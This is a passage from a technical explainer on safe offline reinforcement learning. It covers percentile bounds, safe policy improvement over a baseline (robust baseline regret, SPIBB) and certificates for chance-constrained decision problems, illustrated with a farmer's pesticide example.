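Bounding a percentile requires an extra assumption. If the new policy uses an action that the old one never tried, some of its possible seasons can't appear in the records. A lower bound on the average counts those seasons as returns of 0, which is safe. But leaving them out of the estimate of F makes low returns look rarer than they are, so the percentile bound may be too high. Chandak and colleagues therefore assume that the old policy had some minimum probability of taking every action the new one uses. Estimating the probability of reaching the target avoids the problem, because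 missing seasons count as failures.

The experiments used a simulator of type 1 diabetes treatment, a recommender system and a grid world with hidden information. The bound on the mean was about as tight as one designed only for the mean. Bounds on CVaR took more data to tighten than bounds on the median, since few episodes fall in the tail. Bootstrap versions were much tighter but have no exact guarantee.

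Long episodes remain a problem because the variance of the estimates can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In the example with 10 steps, the farmer needs 59 matching episodes to use the worst return as a bound on the 5th percentile. One old episode in 1,024 matches, so the farmer needs about 60,000 old episodes.

The bounds also assume that the future resembles the past. Chandak and colleagues show how to relax this assumption if the new farm's distribution function differs from the old farm's by at most ε at every point. The farmer then adds ε to the upper limits. With ε = 0.02, a guarantee at α = 0.05 on the new farm requires one at α = 0.03 on the old farm. With ε = 0.05 or more, no useful guarantee at this level is possible. In the recommender experiment, users' interests changed over time, and bounds that ignored the change failed to contain the true distribution.

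### Improving on the current policy

A farmer with a working policy may care less about reaching a fixed target than about not doing worse than now. In *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Simão (2023) argues that decision-makers are unlikely to agree to switch if the new policy might cause a large loss. Methods in this line of work guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the possible datasets, the new policy's average return is at least the current policy's, sometimes minus a small tolerance.

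The usual test compares the new policy's return under its worst plausible model with the current policy's return under its best. This test can reject a new policy that is better under every plausible model. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) gives an example in which the current policy returns either −10 or 10, depending on an unknown factor, and the new policy returns 1 more in either case. The test compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy. It would even reject the current policy as a replacement for itself, since −10 is less than 10.

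Petrik and colleagues instead compare both policies under the same model:

maximise over π the minimum over P in 𝒫 of { ρ(π, P) − ρ(π_B, P) },

where π_B is the current policy, or baseline, and 𝒫 is a rectangular ambiguity set. In the example, the difference is 1 under both models, so the new policy is safe. The optimal value is never negative because keeping the baseline gives 0. Any solution is therefore at least as good as the baseline whenever the true model is in 𝒫.

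The best policy may have to randomise, as with the two pesticides of which exactly one works. If one change helps only under some plausible models and another helps only under the rest, choosing between them by coin toss guarantees an improvement that neither guarantees alone.

This problem is NP-hard, although ordinary robust planning with the same kind of set is easy. Even finding the worst model for a given policy is NP-hard, because a change to the model that lowers the new policy's return may lower the baseline's too. But if the farmer knows exactly what happens under the baseline's actions, the baseline's return is a constant, and ordinary robust planning solves the problem.

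Petrik and colleagues base their approximate algorithm on this exception. The algorithm treats the estimated transition probabilities for the baseline's actions as exact and keeps the uncertainty for all others. This is plausible if the data came from running the baseline, since its actions then have the most data. But if those estimates are wrong, the true model may lie outside the reduced set, and the guarantee no longer applies.

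In a grid problem modelled on customers of a website, the algorithm reliably improved on the baseline even with few samples. It kept the baseline's action where the model was uncertain and changed it elsewhere. Planning with the estimated model alone sometimes did much worse than the baseline. In a second problem, buying and selling electricity with a battery, the algorithm did best in most cases, though the averages cover only five runs.

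*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche et al., 2017) uses a simpler rule, known as SPIBB. The farmer sets a minimum number of observations, N. In each state, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for every action observed fewer than N times. It distributes the remaining probability among the other actions to maximise the return under the estimated model.

Suppose the baseline uses pesticides A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 in some state, the records contain 120, 4 and 60 uses of them, and N = 50. The new policy keeps B at 0.1, even if B did very well, because four trials are too few to act on. It gives the other 0.9 to whichever of A and C looks better.

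With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's average return falls below the baseline's by at most a tolerance ζ. Raising N reduces ζ but allows fewer changes to the baseline's actions. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) also describes Soft-SPIBB, a less restrictive version with a looser bound. In experiments, Soft-SPIBB found better policies and remained safe.

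Laroche and colleagues compared SPIBB with a split-and-test method that used the t-test bound, but they ran that method with δ as high as 0.9 and 1, which means 10% confidence or none. They also computed bounds for several candidates on the test set and picked the candidate with the highest bound, which raises the error rate further. The comparison therefore shows little about split-and-test methods at the usual confidence levels.

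SPIBB and importance weighting both require the baseline's action probabilities. Records of human decisions, such as those from crop management, usually lack them. Simão proves guarantees for SPIBB with a baseline estimated from the data. He also shows that if each part of the state depends on only a few others, using this structure can reduce the data requirement by orders of magnitude. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) also aims to reduce the amount of data needed.

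### Certifying every policy at once

The data must be split when a bound is valid only for a policy chosen independently of the test data. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) gives a bound that holds for a whole class of policies at once. Robust planning does the same for expected returns, but this bound concerns a percentile, since it limits the probability that a run's total discounted cost exceeds a budget d.

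They add the remaining budget to the state and work backwards, much as the farmer did when tracking the amount still needed to reach a target. Since the transition probabilities are unknown, they draw samples for every state and action and build a confidence set 𝒞(s, a) around each estimate. For a given policy, the certificate is

q(s, b, t) = max over p in 𝒞(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · q(s′, b′, t + 1),

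where b is the remaining budget, a is the policy's action and b′ is the budget after paying for it. At the end, q is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise. Lu and Yi round costs up and the initial budget down, so that rounding can't hide a violation.

If every confidence set contains the true probabilities, then for every policy in the class, q is at least the true probability of exceeding the budget. The learner can therefore choose the policy with the highest estimated return among those with q at most α, without a separate test set. If no policy qualifies, the algorithm returns "unresolved".

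To come within ε of the best return among policies that meet the constraint with a margin of m, the algorithm needs, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

S · A · ( 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)m²) )

samples for S states and A actions. Lu and Yi also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and m = 0.01, the two terms are equal, so certifying the constraint costs about as much data as finding a good policy. The result assumes that each action has only a few possible next states. It also assumes a solver that can find the best certified policy, which may itself be a hard problem.

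They tested the method on a battery in a simulated power network with 14 connection points, allowing overloads to exceed the budget in at most 15% of runs. With 1,500 samples per state and action, it produced a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best policy in its class every time. The comparison method limited the average cost strictly enough to imply the same constraint. It produced no policy with up to 10,000 samples, and even with a million, its policy had a slightly lower return. The differences in return were small, however, as the policies found with few samples were within 0.3% of the best.

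For randomised policies and problems without a usable model, Lu and Yi again test the policy separately. They search with a policy gradient, then simulate the resulting policy on fresh runs and accept it only if violations are rare enough. With one constraint, α = 0.05, a margin of 0.04 and 95% confidence, this takes about 4,600 runs, and the policy is accepted if at most 3% of them exceed the budget. The worst-of-59 test needs far fewer runs but requires all of them to stay within the budget, so a policy that exceeds it in 1% of runs would fail the test 45% of the time.
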